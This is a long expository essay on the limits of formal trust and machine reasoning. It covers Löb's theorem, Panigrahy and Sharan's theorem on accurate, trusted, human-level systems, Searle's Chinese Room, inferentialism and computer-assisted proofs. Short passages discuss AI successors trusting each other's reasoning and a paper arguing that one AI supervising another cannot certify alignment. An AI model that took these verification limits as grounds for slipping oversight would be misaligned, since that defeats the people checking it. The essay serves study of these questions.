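In 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem showing that F proves "if Prov(A), then A" only when it proves A itself.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that F proves "if Prov(A), then A" but doesn't prove A. Adding "not A" to F as an axiom gives a new system, which is consistent because F would prove A if "not A" led to a contradiction. The new system proves "not Prov(A)", since it has both "not A" and the conditional. It can also prove that F has no proof of A exactly when the new system is consistent. So it proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

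Suppose mathematicians set F to work on a conjecture and want to know in advance that if F finds a proof, the conjecture is true. F can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself, and then the assurance adds nothing. If F proved such a conditional for every sentence, it would be inconsistent. F can refute "0 = 1", so the conditional for that sentence would let F prove that it has no proof of "0 = 1", which amounts to proving its own consistency.

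People can still have grounds for relying on a formal system, but the grounds have to come from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of the standard axioms of arithmetic using a principle of induction that the axioms can't prove. Someone who doubts the axioms may doubt the principle too. Similarly, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can't supply the reason for believing that its own rules are sound.

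Löb's theorem has also worried people hoping to design AI systems that reason about other AI systems. The blog post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains the problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described. If trusting another agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true, an agent can trust only agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own. This is awkward for a program meant to build a successor at least as capable as itself. The post proposes that an agent could believe its logic is consistent without deriving that belief within the logic. One reply is that the logic and the extra belief together make a new system, which can't prove its own soundness. The reply seems right if the belief works as an additional axiom.

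The problem remains for real computers, which have limited memory and time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for systems with such limits.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Gödel and Löb showed what a system can't prove about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider what other people can prove once they assume that a system never makes a false claim. They use these definitions:

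- An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by printing "don't know". It may make random choices.
- The system is accurate if it makes no false claims. It may abstain as often as it likes, but any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- The system is a human-level reasoning system if it has some chance, however small, of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

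Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Trust here, which can be called formal trust, means only assuming that the system is accurate. This assumption is made by the people who use the system, so they can formally trust an inaccurate system because they tested it badly, or fail to trust an accurate one because nobody has found a way to establish its accuracy.

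Panigrahy and Sharan prove the theorem for the task of checking whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. The system, A, reads a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

Suppose for now that A always halts and makes no random choices. Gödel_program runs A on Gödel_program's own text, which it can do because there are standard ways to write a program that contains a copy of itself. If A outputs "well-behaved", Gödel_program loops forever. Otherwise it returns 0 and stops.

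| Output of A | What Gödel_program does | Is A's claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| "well-behaved" | loops forever | No |
| "not well-behaved" | returns 0 and stops | No |
| "don't know" | returns 0 and stops | A makes no claim |

If A is accurate, it has to output "don't know", and Gödel_program then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work this out in a few lines and conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. A can't output that answer, so it isn't human-level.

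### The proof for any system

A might itself run forever on some programs, and then the simple Gödel_program might never get past its first step. The full proof avoids this by using traces. A trace is a complete record of the steps in one run of A, and anyone can check in finite time whether such a record is valid. The new Gödel_program takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, and works like this:

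- If T is not a valid trace of A running on P, return 0.
- If T is valid and ends with the output that P is well-behaved, run P on the pair (P, T), provided that P accepts such a pair, and return the result with the word "Not" in front.
- In all other cases, return 0.

In one of two lemmas, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if A is accurate, Gödel_program is well-behaved. Checking the trace always ends, so Gödel_program could run forever only while running P. It runs P only when a valid trace shows that A has classified P as well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P then halts on every input, including (P, T), so Gödel_program halts too.

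The other lemma is that A can never output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program. Suppose it could, and let T be the trace of a run in which it did. Now run Gödel_program on the pair (Gödel_program, T). The trace is valid and ends with the right verdict, so Gödel_program runs Gödel_program on this same pair and puts "Not" in front of the result. Its output would have to equal itself with three extra letters, which is impossible.

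This proof has a small gap because it assumes that Gödel_program produces an output on the pair. If A were inaccurate, Gödel_program might keep running itself and never output anything, and there would be no contradiction. In the version published in 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan still state the lemma without requiring A to be accurate. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes that A is accurate, which guarantees that Gödel_program halts on the pair.

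The theorem follows from the two lemmas. People who formally trust an accurate A can prove that Gödel_program is well-behaved, and A can't give this answer. Random choices don't help A, because if it had any chance of outputting "well-behaved", some possible trace would end with that answer, and one such trace is enough for the contradiction.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from halting to any property that depends on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. They also require that A always halts and that running A does not automatically give a program the property. One of their examples is correctly testing whether a number is prime. A prime tester could begin by running A on the tester's own text. If A outputs that the tester is correct, the tester prints "not prime" for every number. Otherwise it does trial division. An accurate A can't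 approve this program, so the program always does the division and gets the right answer. Anyone who formally trusts A could therefore safely use the program to test 8,191 without A's approval.

### Time limits and probabilities

Real computers never run forever, but a version of the halting problem still applies to them, which is to decide whether a program halts within T steps. Running the program for T steps always gives the answer, and Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate system may be unable to find it much faster.

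Their program runs A on the program's own text and the time limit T. If A outputs "does not halt in given time limit", the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that the program does not halt within T steps. It halts only if A has output that it doesn't halt in time, which must be true if A is accurate. The proof is equally short however large T is.

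A can't give the same answer quickly. If A gave it after T′ steps, the program would stop after T′ + c steps, where c is the small fixed number of steps the program takes besides running A. If T′ were at most T − c, the program would stop within the limit, and A's answer would be false. So an accurate A must output "don't know" if it runs for at most T − c steps. With more time, A can wait until the limit has passed and then answer truthfully. If T is a billion billion, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take almost 32 years to reach that limit, while a person who trusts A needs only the short proof.

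Requiring that A is never wrong may seem too strict, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, which they call calibration. If A outputs "halts" with probability p > 0, the probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of p. The same goes for "does not halt". Trusting A now means assuming that it is calibrated. They prove that for any calibrated A that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

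The program runs A on itself over and over to estimate whether p, the probability that A outputs "halts", is above or below one half. It uses a statistical procedure that picks the wrong side with a probability of at most 0.01. If it finds that p is above one half, it loops forever, and if it finds that p is below one half, it stops. There are four cases:

- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01. Calibration requires more than 0.25.
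- If p is exactly 0.5, the procedure has no difference to find and finishes with probability at most 0.1. Calibration requires at least 0.25.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Calibration allows less than 0.75.
- If p is 0, A never outputs "halts", so calibration requires nothing of that answer. The program halts with probability at least 0.99.

Only the last case is possible for a calibrated A, so A never outputs "halts" for a program that almost certainly halts. But the proof doesn't show that A always abstains. Although the program fails to halt with probability at most 0.01, the tolerance of 0.25 still lets A output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. Either way, A is below human level because it never gives the right answer.

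This kind of calibration is also stricter than the usual one. We normally call weather forecasters calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, even if they are badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be within 0.25 on every program, so their theorem doesn't cover a system that is right only most of the time.

### What the human proof assumes

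The person who proves that Gödel_program halts assumes that A is accurate. Without this assumption, they can prove only that Gödel_program halts if A is accurate, and A might be able to prove that too. Lucas faced the same difficulty, with consistency in place of accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan are more careful than Lucas because they include the assumption in their definition of trust and don't claim that people surpass every possible machine.

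But their word "provably" is weaker than it sounds, because they allow people to trust A on the basis of tests as well as mathematical proofs. Suppose a user assumes A is accurate because it got a million test cases right. The user's argument that Gödel_program halts then depends on those tests, whereas trial division shows that 8,191 is prime whatever anyone assumes about a machine. If A makes its first mistake on Gödel_program by outputting "well-behaved", the simple version of the program loops forever, and the user is wrong that it halts.

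The definitions also have the strange consequence that A can stop being human-level without changing internally. Suppose that A is accurate and human-level but nobody trusts it. If one person then starts to assume that A is accurate, that person counts as having a provably correct solution that A can't give, so A is no longer human-level.

If A were also given the premise that it is accurate, it could derive that Gödel_program is well-behaved, but outputting this answer would make the answer false. The people who trust A differ from it because they can act on the premise without making it false.

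The theorem is strongest when people can prove that a system is accurate. Consider a system that outputs "well-behaved" only for programs that carry out each instruction once, from top to bottom, and abstains on all others. People can easily prove that this system is accurate, so the proof that its Gödel_program halts needs no further assumption. But nobody would have thought such a limited system reasons at a human level.

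Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case. They construct a program to defeat A, which may still solve a vast number of other problems. Under their definition, a single such failure puts a system below human level, even if it outperforms every mathematician at everything else. They suggest, more tentatively, that programs that call the system checking them may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities.

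The engineers could also train an improved system, A′, to give the right answer about A's Gödel_program. But one can then write a Gödel_program for A′, just as Lucas could find a new Gödel sentence for each new machine. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that having one general AI system supervise another doesn't solve the problem of certifying safety, because the supervisor needs certifying too. It also argues that no verifier can certify the safety of sufficiently general systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. These limits apply to methods meant to work in every case. Engineers may still be able to verify particular systems, just as mathematicians can prove that trial division halts even though no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

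### Does the same construction bind people?

In a reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Other people can see this and assert it, just as Lucas could assert a truth that his machine couldn't.

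One can do the same with Panigrahy and Sharan's program. Suppose a mathematician, Anna, never types anything false. A computer shows her the program it is running, which waits for her to type whether it will halt. If she types "it will halt", the program loops forever. If she types anything else, it halts. Anna has to type "don't know", but colleagues who assume she is accurate can tell that the program will halt.

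Anna can tell this as well. She knows what she is about to type, so she can tell a colleague that the program will stop, but she can't truthfully type that into the computer. Similarly, if A is a language model, its chain of thought could contain the whole argument, including the conclusion that the program will halt once A abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan count only the final output, so their theorem shows that A can't give a particular answer, not that A can't work it out.

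Their formal proof doesn't cover Anna directly, because Gödel_program has to contain a program for the system it is about, and nobody has a program for a person. Benacerraf made much the same point about Lucas's argument. But the keyboard example doesn't need such a program, so it is hard to see the result as revealing a special weakness of machines. Real mathematicians also aren't accurate in the sense the theorem requires. Mersenne and Kempe both published false claims, and people who sometimes make mistakes can be excellent reasoners without conflicting with the theorem. Turing had asked his critics to make the same allowance for machines.

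### Formal trust and ordinary trust

We usually trust people without assuming they are never wrong. A patient can trust a doctor while knowing that doctors sometimes misdiagnose, and would be foolish to assume that this doctor never does. So the theorem does not show that it is unreasonable to trust or rely on a very capable machine. A system that makes one mistake in a million answers isn't accurate by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from being human-level. The theorem also doesn't apply to a chatbot that wrongly gives 13 × 745 as a factorisation of 9,677.

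The theorem matters to anyone who wants a machine that is never wrong. If people correctly assume that a system never makes a false claim, they can answer some questions that it cannot. So if a company advertises a system as both infallible and able to solve every problem its customers can, customers who believe the first claim have a reason to reject the second. A system that always gives an answer doesn't avoid this problem, because by Turing's theorem it must give some wrong answers about whether programs halt.

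Formal trust also leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by trust, which involves relying on someone and perhaps feeling betrayed if they let you down. An engineer at a rival company might assume that A is accurate because it tests so well, and use this assumption to prove that Gödel_program halts. She would formally trust A even if she relied on it for nothing else and would be delighted to see it fail.

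## From 1975: whether processing symbols can be reasoning

The theorems of Gödel and Turing limit what a machine can get right, but they leave open whether a machine that gets something right did so by reasoning. The main argument that machines can reason combines formal logic with Turing's account of computation. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of the mind on this combination, beginning with his book *The Language of Thought* (1975).

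An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains the puzzle the theory is meant to solve. When someone concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet, the conclusion depends on what the thought about rain means. But if the brain works by physical causes, it is hard to see how the meaning of a thought could make anything happen. The same puzzle would arise about any part of the brain that read the thought and worked out what follows, because that part would itself be reasoning.

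### One deduction, two descriptions

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, logicians and mathematicians such as Gottlob Frege and David Hilbert found ways to write proofs so that each step follows a rule about the shapes of symbols. Here are two such rules, where → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

- Rule 1 (modus ponens): from a line X → Y and a line X, write Y.
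- Rule 2: from a line X ∨ Y and a line ¬X, write Y.

They are enough for the last part of the proof that 8,191 is prime.

| Line | Symbols | Where the line comes from | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ∨ P | premise | Some prime below 90 divides 8,191, or 8,191 is prime. |
| 2 | N → ¬S | premise | If all 24 remainders are nonzero, no prime below 90 divides 8,191. |
| 3 | N | premise | All 24 remainders are nonzero. |
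| 4 | ¬S | Rule 1, lines 2 and 3 | No prime below 90 divides 8,191. |
| 5 | P | Rule 2, lines 1 and 4 | 8,191 is prime. |

A clerk who doesn't know what the letters stand for can write lines 4 and 5. For line 4, the clerk matches the N in line 3 with the N before the arrow in line 2 and copies what follows the arrow. Yet if the premises are true, the lines the clerk writes must be true too. "If X then Y" is false when X is true and Y is false, so when both lines that Rule 1 uses are true, the new line is true. An "or" sentence is true only if at least one side is true, so Rule 2 also produces only true lines from true lines.

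In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that looks at one symbol at a time. A finite table specifies, for each symbol and state of the machine, what to write or erase, which way to move and which state to enter next. He argued that such a machine can carry out any procedure that a clerk can follow by rote. Logic ties the meaning of symbols to their form, and Turing's machine ties their form to physical causes, so a purely physical process can handle symbols in ways that fit their meaning. Real programs soon did this. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the Logic Theorist of 1956, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, one of them more simply than the book does.

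Fodor proposed that human thinking literally works like this. On his theory, we think in an inner language, and reasoning is computation over its sentences. To believe that John loves Mary is to be related in one way to an inner sentence with that meaning, and to hope that he does is to be related to the same sentence in another way. The mind can rearrange the sentence's parts, which explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

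In 2000 Fodor wrote that it hadn't occurred to him that anyone could think the theory was "a very large part of the truth". Applying Rule 1 requires only two lines, but a person looking for the best explanation of some evidence may have to draw on almost anything they know. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker answers that Fodor's objection applies to minds built like Turing machines, and that a mind can be computational without being built like one.

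### What makes the symbols mean anything

The symbols in the table could also be about dinner. Let S mean that the shop is open, P that we eat leftovers and N that it is Sunday. The shop is open or we eat leftovers; if it is Sunday, the shop isn't open; it is Sunday; so we eat leftovers. A machine that works through the five lines does the same thing on either reading. The rules guarantee a true conclusion from true premises on every reading, so they don't single out one reading as the right one.

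Fodor accepted this. In a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, he says that computational processes are formal, meaning they have no access to whether a symbol is true or what it refers to. His example is a program by Terry Winograd that moved simulated blocks and discussed what it was doing in something close to English. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as if the blocks were real, so Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot".

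But Fodor's theory is about symbols that have meaning. He held that there is "no computation without representation", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* notes. If the steps don't give the symbols their meaning, it must come from something else.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a program can never supply understanding. He was rejecting what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, people can tell without being told that he didn't, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

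Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rulebook tells him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the shapes coming in are stories and questions, the shapes he hands out are answers, and the rulebook is the program. People outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning to a few lines. With one assumption separated out, it goes like this:

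1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, whoever or whatever runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

As he could follow any rulebook in the same way, the argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program.

Defenders of the systems reply deny premise 2. They say Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and they hold that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

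Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He also finds it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person alone doesn't. He adds that his stomach can be described as processing information too, but that nobody wants to say it understands.

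Once Searle has memorized everything, it is much harder to deny that he runs the program, so some critics deny premise 1 instead. They argue that running a program might create an understanding of Chinese that doesn't belong to whoever runs it. David Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second person, whose beliefs come from the program. Jack Copeland adds that something inside a person can do what the person can't. Parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them on paper.

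These critics have found a real gap in Searle's argument, because he can't tell by consulting his own mind whether another mind in the same head understands Chinese. But this shows only that a second mind is possible. Searle complains that the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

Defenders of the robot reply accept all four lines and agree that the program alone isn't enough, but they think a computer could understand Chinese if it had a camera and limbs and used its symbols in dealing with real hamburgers. Searle replies that they have given up the claim that thinking is nothing but symbol processing. He also imagines the room, with himself in it, inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no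 more than before.

Fodor, in his reply to Searle, agreed that running the right program isn't sufficient. But he objected that a little man shuffling papers in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every link would fail. This seems right, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

The robot reply is hard to apply to numbers. A camera can connect a symbol with hamburgers, but nobody has ever seen or touched the number 8,191. Millière and Buckner describe another approach, on which a symbol gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it with other symbols. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used it in 2022 to argue that language models learn meanings from text, pointing out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without clearly standing for any object. On this approach,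 the dinner reading fits only because the deduction is so short. If a system also infers "7 does not divide 8,191" and hundreds of similar sentences from P, then P is unlikely to be about leftovers. But it is disputed whether inferences alone can ever narrow the possible readings to one.

### Networks and brains

Searle restated his argument in 1990 without the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form by itself is not sufficient for content. It follows that programs are not sufficient for minds.

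Paul and Patricia Churchland denied the third premise. They compared Searle with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is too low for anyone to see. In the same way, we may feel that form can't produce content only because we know so little about content. The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought that a system built more like a brain, with many simple units working at once, might. Searle answered that a gymnasium full of people who each follow a few of the rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, individually or as a group.

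A language model is a network of simple units, so the Churchlands' hope would extend to it more naturally than to Schank's program. But each of its steps is arithmetic that a person could do by hand, so Searle's argument, if it works at all, also works against language models. Fodor's theory is harder to apply to them because it requires symbols with parts that the system can rearrange. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network either can't be used to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, or is just another way of building a symbol-processing machine. Millière and Buckner regard the question as unsettled for today's models.

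Searle accepted that machines can think. "We are precisely such machines", he wrote, and he thought an artificial machine could think too if its nervous system were enough like ours. He allowed that a different chemistry might also work. But the machine would need the brain's power to cause understanding, and he thought only experiment could show which other materials have it.

Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that send out the same signals in response to the same inputs. The patient would go on talking exactly as before. Yet if the chips lack the power Searle requires, at some point the patient would stop meaning anything by the words. Searle could accept this, since he never claimed that behaviour reveals understanding. But then nobody could use his standard to tell from a machine's answers whether it reasons.

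### Answering for a conclusion

Even if a machine's symbols have meaning, some philosophers would still deny that it reasons, because reasoning involves taking responsibility for what one concludes. This objection comes from work on meaning by Wilfrid Sellars and, later, Robert Brandom. Both held that sentences get their content from inferences, including everyday ones such as the step from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet". For Brandom, norms govern these inferences. Someone who asserts that it has been raining is committed to the streets' being wet, has to give reasons if challenged, and must withdraw the assertion if the reasons fail.

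Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, uses this account to argue that today's language models are not really language users. Computers do move from some sentences to others as someone drawing an inference would, but being disposed to do so is not the same as binding oneself to a norm. Kripke used the example of plus and quus to raise a similar objection to explaining meaning by dispositions.

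Haugeland objected that machines have no stake in being right. In a 1979 essay on language, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist whose work draws on Haugeland's, developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says AI systems are extremely good at reckoning, a kind of informed calculation. People are also capable of judgment, which the University of Toronto, where Smith was a professor, describes as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. In his view, more computing power improves a machine's reckoning, which is not the same as judgment.

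Someone can have a commitment without caring about it. A swindler who promises to repay a loan is committed to repaying it, however little he cares. Similarly, a bored student can reason correctly that 8,191 is prime without caring whether it is. Haugeland and Smith could reply that the swindler and the student care about other things, while nothing matters to a computer. But this reply makes caring a requirement for being a reasoner in general, and they would need a further argument to show that each piece of reasoning depends on it.

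### Commitment under challenge

One reply to Brandom's objection describes commitment by how a system responds to challenges. Suppose a chatbot states that 2,047 is prime and concludes that 4,094, which is twice as large, has only four divisors. A user objects that 23 × 89 = 2,047. A committed speaker has to withdraw both the claim and the conclusion drawn from it (4,094 has eight divisors). If the user objects that 8,191 can't be prime because it equals 90 × 91, the speaker should reject the objection, since that product is 8,190. The ten-line program can only print "prime" again. A system that responded well to good and bad challenges on many subjects would be keeping track of what it had said and what followed from it.

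Paul Horwich's theory of meaning supports this approach. As Janović and Babič (2026) explain in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Horwich holds that one can work out which sentences people accept from what they say and do, and that a speaker can use a word correctly without any particular inner state accompanying it. They set out this theory to compare chatbots with human speakers.

Sellars's account of how children learn to speak also supports the reply. Children can't start by consulting the rules of language, because they would need another language to state them in. Adults who know the rules reward some responses and discourage others until the children's speech fits the pattern. Only later can the children state a rule and criticize themselves by it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, compare this to training chatbots on answers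 that people have ranked. They argue that norms enter the model in this way, though they acknowledge tensions with Brandom's philosophy and say that their claims need more empirical work. The comparison fits the first stage of Sellars's account better than the second, because rankings can teach a model to conform to a rule without teaching it to criticize itself by that rule.

Millière and Buckner discuss how a state inside a network could be mistaken, rather than just unusually caused. If training selected the state because it tracks some feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, then the state is wrong when it registers "plural" for a singular subject. Researchers can check whether this state produced the wrong verb by changing it and seeing whether the verb changes. The history of selection may therefore provide a standard of correctness that the network's present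 dispositions don't. But this standard applies to a single state, and they say it is still unclear whether the patterns models learn have the normative force of real inferences.

It is also unclear who or what would hold the commitment. GPT-4 treated 13 as a factor of 9,677 in one answer and denied it in another. A person who said both things would have to take one back. A model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, usually without carrying anything over between them, so a false claim it retracts in one may reappear in the next. The commitment could instead belong to a single conversation, but it would then end when that conversation ended.

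Sambrotta would accept a machine as a reasoner if people could hold it to account as they do one another, by demanding answers and by praising or punishing it. It would have to learn from this and experience punishment as punishment, which Sambrotta thinks current systems can't do. Defenders of the behavioural reply would ask only that it respond to challenges in the right way, whatever it feels. For Haugeland and Smith, even a perfect record of such responses would not be enough unless being right mattered to the machine. People who care about being right often recheck their work before anyone asks, but rechecking doesn't show that a machine cares, because a programmer can easily write a routine that checks every answer twice.

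## From 1976: believing a theorem because a computer proved it

Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a computer's results long before anyone had settled whether computers reason. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border get different colours, a result known as the four colour theorem. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question back to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. Part of the proof was a computer calculation too long to check by hand.

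### A calculation nobody could check

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If it has a country with only three neighbours, shrink that country to a point. The new map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the missing country when we put it back. Four colours are therefore enough for the original map too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a country with three neighbours.

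Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain it. Proving the theorem requires a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, and Kempe thought he had shown that each of these cases was reducible. In 1890 Heawood found a gap in his proof, in the case of five neighbours.

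Appel and Haken replaced that case with 1,482 larger arrangements. They showed largely by hand that one of these must always occur, and ran a computer for about 1,200 hours to show that each is reducible. Roughly, the program went through the colourings of the ring of countries around an arrangement and checked that each colouring could be extended to the countries inside, if necessary after swapping some colours outside the arrangement. Some rings have 14 countries and 199,291 different colourings, even when colourings that differ only by swapping one colour for another throughout are counted as the same.

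In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, the philosophers Tanswell and Berg (2025) are not entirely convinced that 1,482 cases would exhaust human patience, since the phone game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But a single case can require working through 199,291 starting positions, and no level of the game requires that.

### Proof or experiment?

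Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it also rests on experience, as knowledge of the temperature does. People had usually taken mathematics to be a priori. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem was an exception:

1. Appel and Haken's proof works only if all the arrangements on their list are reducible.
2. No mathematician has worked through the calculations that show this. Mathematicians believe it because a computer printed the result.
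3. The printout is a good ground only if the computer and its program work properly.
4. People know from experience, and not from a proof, that such machines work properly.
5. So people know the four colour theorem only a posteriori.

The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that this knowledge is "qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments". For example, Tanswell and Berg recount that the mathematician Thomas Nicely was computing sets of primes when he found that early Pentium processors sometimes got divisions wrong.

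Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on someone having calculated correctly. Anyone who shows by trial division that 8,191 is prime assumes that they did the 24 divisions correctly, and if they repeat the divisions to check, they must assume the same about the second attempt. People are worse than computers at routine calculation, so a long traditional proof may be more likely to contain an error than Appel and Haken's.

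This reply makes the four colour theorem less of an exception, but it doesn't show that we know the theorem a priori. If relying on a calculation makes mathematics experimental, then mathematicians have been experimenting for as long as they have calculated. One can accept that conclusion or deny that relying on a calculation makes mathematics experimental.

### Burge on memory and machines

Tyler Burge took the second option in 1998. According to a review of his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding*, he distinguishes two ways a belief can be reasonable. People have a justification for a belief when they can cite good reasons for it. They can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any reasons, and even without having the concept of a reason.

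Suppose a mathematician on page 30 of a proof uses a lemma that she remembers proving on page 4. Her premises include the lemma but not the claim that her memory is reliable. On Burge's view, she needn't test her memory before relying on it, though she loses her entitlement if she learns that she has misremembered. Adding a premise about her memory wouldn't help much, because she would have to remember that premise too and would then need another, which is the kind of regress Achilles faced.

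Burge argues that a computer can play the same role as memory. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done with enough time, and they could have said at any stage which arrangement it was checking and how. They inferred the theorem from the reasoning the program carried out for them, without a premise about the reliability of computers. They tested the program, but on this view the tests established only that the machine could do their reasoning for them. Their grounds for the theorem are still mathematical, and they keep those grounds unless they find reason to suspect a malfunction.

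Tymoczko could object that the same argument would let people read a thermometer a priori. Burge answers that we use memory in reasoning itself, while a thermometer brings in new information from the world. Appel and Haken's program seems closer to memory, but this depends partly on who is using it. The engineer who designed a calculator's prime-number lamp can regard it as doing trial division for her, whereas a customer who doesn't know what is inside can only treat it as an instrument. Most people who believe the four colour theorem are more like the customer, and many also rely on mathematicians' word.

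### Tests of a proper proof

Even if Burge is right about entitlement, one can still ask whether Appel and Haken produced a proof. Tanswell and Berg discuss three conditions philosophers have proposed for a proof.

Tymoczko required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a rational agent can understand, review and verify it as a complete whole. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is easily surveyable. The four colour proof is not, but neither is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. That proof combines results from many mathematicians and runs to thousands of pages, and no single person could take it all in. A mathematician who accepts the classification therefore can't reject the four colour theorem just because its proof is unsurveyable.

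Even the mathematicians who worked on the classification believe that its proof contains many errors. They accept it because they think it is fixable, meaning experts could easily correct all the errors without substantial new mathematics. Joshua Habgood-Coote and Tanswell proposed this condition in 2023. Kempe's proof fails it because repairing the gap Heawood found took another 86 years and a computer.

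Kenny Easwaran's 2009 condition, transferability, requires that a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step of the proof. The Miller–Rabin test, a fast method for finding primes, doesn't meet it. To test 2,047, one raises a smaller number to the power 1,023 (half of 2,046) and finds the remainder on division by 2,047. If 2,047 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 2,046. (Some numbers need a few extra steps.) If the smaller number is 2, then 2,047 passes, although it equals 23 × 89. This is because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves remainder 1, and so 2¹⁰²³, which is (2¹¹)⁹³, also leaves remainder 1. If the smaller number is 3, then 2,047 fails.

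An odd number that isn't prime passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible starting numbers. If 20 starting numbers are chosen at random, the chance that it passes with all of them is below one in a trillion. But suppose someone shows an expert ten passes for 2,047, which isn't prime, using the starting numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. Every calculation is correct, but 2,047 passes each time because the starting numbers are powers of 2. The expert needs to know that the tester chose the starting numbers at random, which the calculations can't show.

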